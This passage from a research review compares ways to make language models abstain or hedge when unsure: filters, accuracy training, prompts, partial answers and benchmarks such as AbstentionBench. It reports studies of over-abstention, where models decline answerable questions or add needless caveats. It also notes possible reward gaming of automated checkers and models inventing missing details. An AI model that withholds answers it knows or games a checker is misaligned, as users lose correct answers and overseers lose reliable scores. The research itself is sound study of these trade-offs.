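| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

TAPS's risk was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. Even without accuracy training, the filter beat both on average. At the same coverage, a developer who used either method would therefore have given users fewer right answers than one who added a filter to the untrained model.

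The result against TruthRL is much closer, and TAPS is better described as matching it than beating it. TAPS had 1.5 points lower risk on average and won 17 of 27 comparisons. It won all nine on Qwen3-8B, the one model built to reason before answering, but only eight of 18 on the other two models, where its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. Over all 27 comparisons, the advantage comes to about 0.4 more right answers per 100 questions. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the average lead shrinks to 0.17 points.

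TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because the operator can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. Across the three TruthRL rewards, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen3-8B answered 79.1%, 78.1% and 76.7% of the questions. Adding a filter to TruthRL can only lower coverage, because the filter can't restore answers that the model never wrote. Training can also give the operator control over coverage, as He and colleagues showed with a model that follows a threshold in the prompt.

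### When accuracy training weakens the signal

Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but it often made the model's confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This decline was largest in Llama. On TriviaQA, with a semantic-entropy filter set to R-Tuning's coverage, the error rate among Llama's released answers rose from 7.1% to 9.7% after accuracy training. The filter also withheld more right answers than before.

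Fitting a new probe to the trained model largely avoided this problem. In the same comparison, risk with a probe fell from 8.2% to 6.0%. Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of the 90 comparisons between models with and without it, using either the probe or semantic entropy. Developers who keep an old filter after retraining a model may therefore lose right answers without knowing it.

### Training the filter instead of the model

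Terven and colleagues also left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate scorer. This is the scorer that released far more answers than recalibrated P(True) at a threshold of 0.85. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each, then trained a small set of added parameters to predict whether each of the 8,000 answers was right, given the question and the answer.

On new TriviaQA questions, the trained selector raised coverage (the share of questions answered) from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, it gave 10 or 11 more right answers, up from about 16 to 26, while wrong answers stayed between 4 and 5. These figures are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

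Most of the extra coverage came at the threshold of 0.85. At 0.65, the old P(True) filter and the selector answered nearly the same share of questions (40.2% and about 41%), but risk fell from 23.0% with the filter to 16.2% with the selector. Using the same labels to readjust the old P(True) scores hardly changed coverage or risk, so having more labelled answers doesn't alone explain the improvement.

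The selector scored worse than always abstaining on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries that were harder for the model. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43.0% of those wrong. Its average score was −0.012 per question, compared with −0.031 for the old filter and 0 for always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were.

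The selector ranked answers on NQ-Open quite well, with an AUROC of 0.787. The old filter had a slightly lower AUROC on TriviaQA but still scored above zero there. The main reason the selector scored below zero on NQ-Open was probably that the researchers had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA, where answers with the same raw output were more likely to be right. Strict grading also lowered the score. After a human corrected a sample of the grades, the score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt.

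Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same problem with P(True) in 12 versions of small open models. When the scale was set on TriviaQA, a filter with a threshold of 0.75 let through so many wrong answers on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, that always abstaining would have scored better. When the scale was set on PopQA, the filter was too cautious on TriviaQA. So a filter set up with hard questions may withhold right answers to easy ones. The number of labelled questions also matters. At a threshold of 0.75, one of Moon's models scored worse than always abstaining when its filter was set up with 100 labelled questions, but better with 200.

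### Telling the model to abstain

An instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure takes less work to add than any filter, but its effect is hard to predict. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave such an instruction to GPT-4o, and the model then declined one of the ten questions it could have answered from the text supplied. The instruction also reduced unsupported answers from 30% of all 50 questions to none.

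Hintsanen also tested a filter based on agreement between responses, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. It withheld no answers to the ten answerable questions. But when two supplied sources contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o answer seven times out of ten, because the model kept using the same source. Combining the filter with the instruction stopped these answers but brought back the needless abstention.

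Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on PopQA in *I-CALM*. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a correct answer. They compared a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, a filter on the model's stated confidence, and their own I-CALM prompt. In that prompt, they asked the model to rate its confidence, offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence.

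| Model and method | Coverage | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain instruction | 29.0% | 46.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence filter | 56.4% | 82.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 80.8% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain instruction | 70.4% | 83.6% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence filter | 70.6% | 85.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 87.9% | 50.1% |
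| Llama 3 8B, plain instruction | 0.2% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence filter | 44.7% | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 80.5% | 68.5% |

The same kind of instruction left Gemini answering most questions but made Llama decline nearly all of them. GPT-5 mini lost more than half its right answers, although it would have been right on only about 36% of the questions it declined. That is below a threshold of 0.5, so GPT-5 mini passes the test on declined questions, and some of the lost answers were probably guesses.

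I-CALM kept more correct answers than the confidence filter for Gemini and Llama, and slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini. Without the request for a confidence rating, GPT-5 mini's coverage under I-CALM fell from 56% to 25%, and its abstentions were less well matched to the questions it would have got wrong.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how often models abstain more than the stated confidence threshold does. Moon told models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, and on average they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

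At a threshold of 0.5, these models answered 7% of the questions under the instruction and got 82% of those right. A filter using recalibrated P(True) released 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. Per 100 questions, the filter released about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones, compared with 6 right and 1 wrong under the instruction. When Moon compared the two methods at the same coverage, there was no clear difference in accuracy. Under the instruction, the models answered a reasonable selection of questions, but far too few. The filter had an advantage because its scores were recalibrated using labelled answers to the same set of questions.

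Larger models have followed stated confidence thresholds only loosely. Moon points out that in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of multiple-choice questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. Each question had four options, so even a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. Abstaining meant asking a better-informed model for help, which may have made abstaining more attractive. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had to look for another wording.

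A separate filter can correct some of this by deciding whether to give the model's answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on very hard exam questions in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with penalties of 10 or more for an error. The models rarely abstained. A filter that withheld answers when the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty improved all ten scores, raising GPT-5-mini's from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so the models would still have done better by always abstaining.

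### Cost, model size and longer answers

Every filter takes extra computation, if only to write answers that nobody will see. P(True) and the selector from Terven and colleagues each need one more scoring step per answer. Semantic entropy needs about ten more responses, plus comparisons between them. Hintsanen's combined system makes about 22 model calls per question. A probe takes almost no computation to run, but it needs the model's internal states, which a company that rents the model through an online service usually can't see. Zong and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-5 mini or Gemini either.

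Training a filter can still take less time than retraining the model. Terven and colleagues spent 1.9 hours training three filters and 23.7 hours on twelve reinforcement learning runs. The best of the four reinforcement learning variants answered 27.6% of the TriviaQA questions and got 22.1% of those wrong. The filter answered more questions and got a smaller share wrong. But the reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions, so they are weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

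The main comparisons between filters and training used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. P(True) improved with model size in experiments by Kadavath and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues, so filters may lose fewer right answers in larger models. Zhang and colleagues list larger models, questions with retrieved documents, and multi-step tasks as untested.

Nearly all these experiments used questions with one short answer. Suppose a paragraph makes ten independent claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.35, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the whole paragraph, including nine true claims on average. Farquhar and colleagues instead split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement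 among the answers identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true. A system that scores each claim this way can remove the doubtful ones and keep the rest.

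## Hedged, vague and shortened answers

Scoring each claim separately lets a system keep most of a paragraph when only part of it is doubtful. But a long answer can lose correct information even if the model never says "I don't know", and a test that counts abstentions would not detect the loss. For example, the model may leave out a date, replace it with "in the early twentieth century", or put "reportedly" in front of every fact.

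### Precision and completeness

Suppose a model writes a biography that makes 20 claims, 14 of them true and 6 false. Its *precision*, the share of claims that are true, is 70%. A filter then removes the 8 claims the model is least certain of, which leaves 11 true claims and 1 false one. Precision rises to 92%, and the filter has removed 3 true claims and 5 false ones, or 0.6 true claims for each false one. Removing 8 claims at random would on average remove 5.6 true claims and 2.4 false ones, or 2.3 true claims for each false one.

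Precision has the same loophole as accuracy on attempted questions. If the filter kept only the most certain claim, it would raise precision to 100% but remove 13 of the 14 true claims.

The usual remedy is to measure *completeness* as well. This is the number of true claims in the answer divided by K, the number a full answer should contain. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are true, the harmonic mean of precision and completeness is

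F1 = 2F/(T + K).

The table applies this to the biography with two values of K.

| Version | Precision | F1 with K = 20 | F1 with K = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| The 12 surest claims | 92% | 69% | 85% |
| The surest claim | 100% | 10% | 13% |

The one-claim biography now scores badly, but whether filtering raises the score depends on K, the number of facts a full biography needs. Filtering lowers the score slightly if K is 20 and raises it if K is 14, the number of true facts the model originally gave. K is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can list everything a biography ought to contain.

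Counting claims also misses vagueness. "Born on 14 May 1911", "born in 1911" and "born in the 1910s" each count as one claim. For a reader who knows only the century, the first narrows the birth date to one day in about 36,500, and the last only to one decade in ten. If the model has a 0.5 chance of being right about the day and a 0.97 chance of being right about the decade, precision and the count of true claims will both be higher on average when it gives the decade. That is the better answer if the model knows only the decade. But if the model reliably gets the day right, a reader who is told only the decade loses the exact date, and neither measure shows that loss.

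### Rewarding detail as well as truth

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning to make the long answers of Llama 3.1 8B more accurate. They warn that a reward for precision alone can teach a model to give much shorter answers, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than 50 facts without a mistake. Their full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μQ.

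A program splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results to find F and T. The first term is a slightly adjusted form of precision, and the second rewards detail. Q is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. Q is meant to stop the trained model from padding its answers with true but irrelevant facts. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count.

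The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. "Supported" claims are those the search results confirmed. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
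| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut total claims per answer from about 46 to 40, but supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The "+ 1" in the first term may be part of the reason. An answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5 on that term, while one with 50 true claims scores 0.98. The three versions of the invented biography would score 0.67, 0.85 and 0.50, so the one-claim version comes last.

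The answers became less relevant. GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers to those of the precision-trained model, and adding the reward for detail strengthened that preference, although precision and detail both improved. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on precision and on the number of supported claims, even though it tells the reader only one thing about Wildes.

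Chen and colleagues chose precision and quality for their main model and put no weight on detail. It made 5.5 more supported claims per answer than the original model and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones. These totals show no trade-off, a much better result than most abstention training achieves on short questions. But they don't show whether the model kept the facts it used to give. It could have dropped some true claims about a person and added a larger number of others.

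Two simpler methods did worse. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten attempts at each question raised precision to 55.9%, but supported claims fell by a quarter, to 17.5 per answer. The researchers then added direct preference optimization, using pairs of answers that differed in precision but had nearly the same length. This raised supported claims to 25.7 per answer, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 37.8% of the time. All these results come from one small model, and no human checked the claims. Similar programs computed both the reward and the final score, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what the checker accepts.

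Another way to discourage omissions is to decide beforehand what an answer should cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a checklist of facts prepared for each question before training. Unlike a count of supported claims, a checklist can show that an answer left out a particular fact. The same reward also penalizes long or repetitive answers, which pushes the model to state its facts in fewer words.

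### Leaving out the unreliable parts

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) applies the idea behind "I don't know" fine-tuning to parts of an answer. The method prepares its training data in four steps:

1. The model answers a question in the usual format, after seeing four example answers.
2. A program splits the answer into fragments, such as single facts, steps of a calculation or lines of code.
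3. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, compares the fragments with a reference answer or a Wikipedia article.
4. In a biography, the program removes the wrong facts and keeps the rest. In a calculation or a computer program, where each part builds on the one before, it cuts everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here".

Fine-tuning on these shortened answers teaches the model to stop where its knowledge tends to run out. The researchers have the model answer each question five times, then build the training answer from a weaker attempt to make it more cautious or a stronger attempt to make it less cautious.

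One of their examples shows how the cautious setting can remove things the model knows. Asked about the saint Daniel the Stylite, the model gave four correct facts in its stronger attempt, including his birth around 409 and his death on 11 December 493. The training answer for the most cautious setting contains only the date of death. Some of the omitted facts may have been lucky guesses, but the statement that he was a Christian saint almost certainly was not.

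The researchers trained Llama 3 70B in this cautious way on a mixture of biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming. In its answers, 87% of fragments were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning on full reference answers, but completeness was 25%, about half the standard model's level. If these averages can be combined, the standard model gave about 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones for every 100 that full answers required, while the HALT model gave 25 correct and 4 wrong. On those figures, the HALT model lost about 0.53 correct fragments for each error removed, whereas removing fragments at random would have lost 1.04.

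With less cautious settings, answers left out less. The conference version of *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* reports average gains of 15% in fragment correctness and 4% in F1 over the comparison methods.

As in the invented biography, the result depends on what counts as a complete answer. The researchers calculated F1 once against everything a full answer should contain and once against only what the model had got right before fine-tuning. The table shows the results for biographies. "All or nothing" is Cheng and colleagues' method of training the model either to answer in full or to decline.

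| Model | Full biography: standard / all or nothing / HALT | What the model got right before: standard / all or nothing / HALT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 / 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 / 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.44 / 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 / 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.15 / 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.21 / 0.19 / 0.57 |

HALT does far better than standard fine-tuning in every case when answers are measured against what the model could state, but worse for Mistral and Gemma when they are measured against a full biography. Many of the people were obscure, and these two models got only about 6% of their biographical claims right to begin with, so HALT had few correct claims to keep.

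Partial answers have a clearer advantage over all-or-nothing abstention in programming, where one wrong line can make the whole answer count as wrong. The all-or-nothing models scored between 0.01 and 0.19 when measured against a full answer, and the HALT models scored between 0.34 and 0.44. This probably overstates the benefit to users. While half a biography is still useful, half a program may not run, and a calculation that stops at "Unsure from here" doesn't give the number the user asked for.

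HALT hardly helped on medical questions, where its F1 was within 0.02 of the score for a crude method that cut fragments from the end of each answer to match HALT's length. The models already got most medical fragments right, and in step-by-step answers the errors come at the end anyway, because everything after the first mistake counts as wrong. In a check of 300 answers per subject, the larger model also mislabeled about 0.3 of 9.6 facts per biography and 1.1 of 7.9 lines per program, so some training answers must have stopped too early or too late.

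### Marking claims instead of removing them

The HALT researchers also tried leaving the doubtful fragments in place and labelling them as uncertain. The unlabelled text was about as accurate as with ordinary HALT, and the full answers, including the labelled fragments, were about as complete as after standard fine-tuning. The reader therefore gets the same warning without losing the text. The researchers left biographies out of this test because the score didn't penalise errors labelled as uncertain, so a model could add any number of facts with that label.

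Wu and colleagues chose to mark uncertain steps rather than delete them, because a mathematical solution is hard to follow with a step missing. Their model writes out the whole solution, with a confidence level for each step and a short explanation of any doubt. The interface highlights steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

The researchers had labels only for final answers, not for individual steps, so they had to combine the steps' confidence values into one number that they could reward. They tried two methods, multiplying the values and taking the lowest. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps and the model gives each a confidence of 0.8. The product is 0.11, which is suitably low for a wrong answer, so training does little to change the values, even though every step still looks fairly safe to the reader. If the lowest value is used instead, the model has to give at least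 one step a confidence of 0.11 to get the same result, and its best choice is the step most likely to be wrong.

The table shows how well this worked on the 100 very hard problems of BeyondAIME. GPT-5 judged whether each claim was right. The last column, calculated from the reported results, gives the number of wrong claims marked minus the number of right claims marked, per 100 claims. It assumes a threshold of 0.5.

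| Model | Claims that were right | AUROC | Wrong minus right claims marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.8% | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, product | 49.7% | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, minimum | 53.7% | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.72 | 0.0 |

The minimum was better at picking out weak steps, although the product was better for judging whole solutions. But 46 of every 100 claims from the model trained with the minimum were wrong, so a net 7.9 is modest. The model's calibration error for single claims was also large, at 0.26. Gemini's marks made no net difference at this threshold, but its readers would have seen far fewer wrong claims.

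The critic worked well as a confidence score for whole answers but was useless for grading individual steps. It predicts whether the final answer will be right, so its score fell when the model detected a contradiction rather than at the earlier step that caused it.

### What a hedge costs the reader

A hedged claim still gives readers the information, but they have to decide how far to trust it. In the 100-question example from the first section, suppose the model answers everything and hedges the 50 answers with the lowest chance of being right. It then hedges 35 of its 40 wrong answers and 15 of its 60 right ones. If it hedged 50 answers at random, it would hedge about 20 wrong and 30 right. The overall rate of hedging is the same in both cases, so researchers have to count hedges on right and wrong answers separately to judge how good the hedging is.

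The value of the hedges depends on what readers do with them. Suppose a reader checks every hedged answer, which takes k points off the score, and the check always shows whether the answer is right. If p is the chance that an answer is right, a hedged answer has an expected score of p − k. A plain answer has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, where L is the penalty for an error. Hedging is therefore better than abstaining when p is above k, and a plain answer is better than a hedged one when p is above 1 − k/L.

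With a penalty of 2 and a deduction of 0.3 for checking, the model should answer plainly when its chance of being right is above 0.85, hedge when it is between 0.3 and 0.85, and abstain when it is below 0.3. If it could only answer or abstain, it should answer above 0.67. The table compares four policies on the same 100 questions. The model has a 0.9 chance of being right on 50 of them, a 0.4 chance on 30 and a 0.15 chance on 20.

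| Policy | Right answers the reader gets | Checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything plainly | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| Answer the strongest 50, decline the rest | 45 | 0 | 35 |
| Answer the strongest 50, hedge the next 30, decline 20 | 57 | 30 | 38 |
| Hedge everything | 60 | 100 | 30 |

Hedging the middle group keeps 12 right answers that abstaining would lose, but loses 9 points to checks. Hedging the strongest group gains only 10 points, by preventing 5 errors, and loses 15 to checks. Hedging every answer doesn't help the reader decide what to check, even if each "I think" is literally true.

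Hedged answers lose this benefit if readers don't check them. Readers who discard every hedged answer learn no more than if the model had declined to answer, while those who ignore the hedges are misled as often as if there were none. Needless hedging could lead more readers to ignore hedges, because a reader who keeps finding that hedged answers are right has less reason to check the next one.

Some experiments on long answers used a language model in place of human readers. When a GPT model compared HALT's answers with those of the original Llama 3 70B, it preferred HALT's in 66% of the biographies where it had a preference. For mathematics, medicine and programming, the figure was only 42% to 45%. This fits the idea that leaving facts out of a biography does less harm than leaving a solution unfinished. But these are a model's preferences, so they don't show whether people would trust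 HALT's answers more or make fewer mistakes with them.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also write rules for how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Taken literally, this counts against needless hedging as well as fabrication. A model misreports its uncertainty if it says "I'm not certain, but" before a fact it always gets right, or if it states a guess without a hedge.

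The Spec also says the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear and can take a side when asked, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). An earlier update, in August, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

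Earlier versions of the Model Spec treated hedging as a default that was easy to override. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and avoiding factual errors as a user-level rule. OpenAI (2025) explained that context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. A user who asked for one-word answers might therefore turn off hedging without mentioning it, but the model would still have to avoid errors. The same document listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose.

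In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He makes this criticism of the examples in general, but it would matter for hedging. A model should obviously state Einstein's birthday plainly and admit that it doesn't know a stranger's. It is harder to decide how it should present a fact it gets right three times out of four, because the best response depends on how serious an error would be and how hard the answer is to check.

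Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update may have widened the difference. Training that rewards guessing or silence can undermine either document. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of what the company intends than of how often its models hedge.

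## Whether caution learned on one task spreads to others

Developers write rules about uncertainty for everything a model does, but researchers usually teach abstention with one kind of question, such as trivia. A model trained to decline questions about obscure birthdays might not learn to abstain on other tasks, or it might abstain too often and decline mathematics problems it could solve. Training that rewards only right answers might instead make a model answer questions that have no answer.

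Most studies of whether caution spreads use *unanswerable* questions, which nobody could answer from the information given. A model loses no correct answers by declining these, so only the answerable questions in a test can show how many correct answers it withholds out of caution.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

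- questions with no known or agreed answer
- questions that assume something false
- questions whose answers have changed since the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- problems that leave out a necessary detail
- questions whose meaning is unclear

A small language model judges whether each response is an abstention, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. *Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions that the tested model declines. *Precision* is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, so declining answerable questions lowers it. Precision was generally high, so Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall.

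High precision, meaning that most of the questions a model declines are unanswerable, is weak evidence that the model still gives the right answers it knows. Precision depends on the mix of questions. On a set with nine unanswerable questions for every answerable one, a model that declined everything would have a precision of 90%. The labels also show only whether a question has an answer, not whether the model knows it.

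Low precision can mislead too, because AbstentionBench counts an answer with caveats as an abstention. Pan and colleagues' results on the benchmark imply that one dataset had only 23 answerable questions. Their trained Qwen3-8B counted as abstaining on 12 of these, yet all 23 of its responses counted as correct. Unless the grader made many mistakes, the model was adding caveats to right answers rather than withholding them.

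### Training for accuracy

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. The chains of thought often mentioned that a detail was missing, but the models then made it up and gave a definite answer.

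They also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Fine-tuning and preference training raised recall for most kinds of question, though not for problems with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, lowered recall. In a separate test, giving one reasoning model more time to think raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The pattern was similar in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models decline unsuitable instructions for robots. More reasoning effort lowered abstention across the newer GPT-5.4 family.

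Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but that reply earned no more than a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of unsolvable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

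To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions and rewarded the models for declining to answer those. The table compares the models with and without this change. Accuracy is the average over five sets of solvable problems, calculated from the reported results.

| Model | Unsolvable mathematics declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on solvable mathematics |
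|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

The loss of accuracy, which Song and colleagues call minimal, was small on average but uneven. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, although that set has only 40 problems. The smallest model lost about as much accuracy as Llama and still gave answers to nearly all the unsolvable math problems.

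The reward helps explain why accuracy would fall most on hard problems. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is solvable, and has a chance q of solving it if it's solvable. When 10% of the problems are unsolvable, declining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9 × q, so declining is better if q is below 0.11. When 30% are unsolvable, the break-even point rises to 0.43. At 50% it reaches 1, so the model should decline whenever it can't tell. In the experiments, making half the problems unsolvable cut average accuracy from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Song and colleagues did not report how many solvable problems the models declined, so some of this loss may come from wrong answers rather than withheld ones.

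The jump on factual questions is the most striking sign of transfer, because the models had trained only on mathematics. But all 1,032 factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that had started declining every factual question, even one about Einstein's birthday, would have scored 100%. The result shows that abstention spread, but not whether the models could still tell which questions to decline.

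### From trivia to reasoning

Pan and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from factual questions to mathematics. Whichever of four methods they used to train Qwen3-8B to abstain, it still got 97.9% to 98.5% of solvable word problems right. They don't give its accuracy before training, but it can't have fallen by more than about two percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 99% of abstentions on the same set were on unsolvable problems. Training these models to abstain on factual questions therefore did not make them noticeably more likely to abstain on easy mathematics.

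Three commercial models in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, abstained on 62% to 68% of the unsolvable word problems and never on a solvable one. Gemini 3 also did not needlessly decline any of the controversial questions, since its precision there was 100%. Pan and colleagues nevertheless accuse it of severe over-abstention on those questions, where its accuracy was 50%.

The evidence that models lose correct answers is stronger when a prompt makes abstention easy. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding the option "Unknown" to true-or-false reasoning problems lowered accuracy on the answerable ones by 19.8 points. The models' written reasoning hardly changed. A program failed to find the right answer in it 37.0% of the time with the option and 34.4% without it. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean"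 instead of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect.

When the researchers removed the option and asked again, the models got 52.5% to 83.4% of the withheld answers right. Guessing would get 50%, so models at the low end had withheld little more than guesses, while those at the high end had withheld many answers they could work out. The paper concludes that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, amplifies the effect, but it doesn't trace the effect to training on "I don't know".

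### Training on one problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, show that abstention can spread after very little training. They trained a model on a single arithmetic problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the price of the first 16 minutes. They told a frozen copy of the model to answer if the information was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. Over ten updates, they trained the model to behave like this copy without the instruction.

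They tested the result on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science, many of them from AbstentionBench. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including those for a second problem, about the cost of potting soil, that gives no price.

| Version | Answerable: right / declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.6% / 0.0% | 47.0% |
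| Untrained, with the instruction | 90.3% / 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% / 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% / 3.2% | 86.1% |
| Trained on the potting-soil problem | 82.6% / 6.5% | 81.7% |

The effect came from the missing information. When Li and Gu put the missing price back into the payphone problem and trained on that instead, the model declined 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, about the same as before training. In its reasoning, the untrained model identified what was missing from 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but it answered 135 of those anyway. After training on the payphone problem without the price, it identified what was missing from 356 and answered only 16 of those.

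The caution reduced the share of answerable questions the model got right. The share it neither got right nor declined to answer barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.7%, so on balance the new abstentions replaced right answers rather than errors. The numbers are small, since 3.2% of 340 is 11 questions. The larger Qwen3-8B lost 3.0 points of accuracy in the same way.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If 10 in every 100 questions are unanswerable, training on the payphone problem prevents about one more unsupported answer than the plain instruction does, but loses about three more right answers. Training on the mixed problems lost far fewer right answers, probably because two fifths of the problems were solvable. Li and Gu think the solvable problems weakened the training, but those problems may also have helped preserve right answers. Li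 and Gu also found that longer training on the single problem increased needless abstention on the graduate science questions, where a model's lack of knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

### Searching instead of guessing

A model with a search tool can search instead of guessing or staying silent. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) used this option to teach abstention indirectly in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*. They presented the method, called *MASH*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The model earns a reward for a right answer, but a smaller one if it searched more than necessary. When the researchers take the search tool away, they treat any attempt to search as "I don't know".

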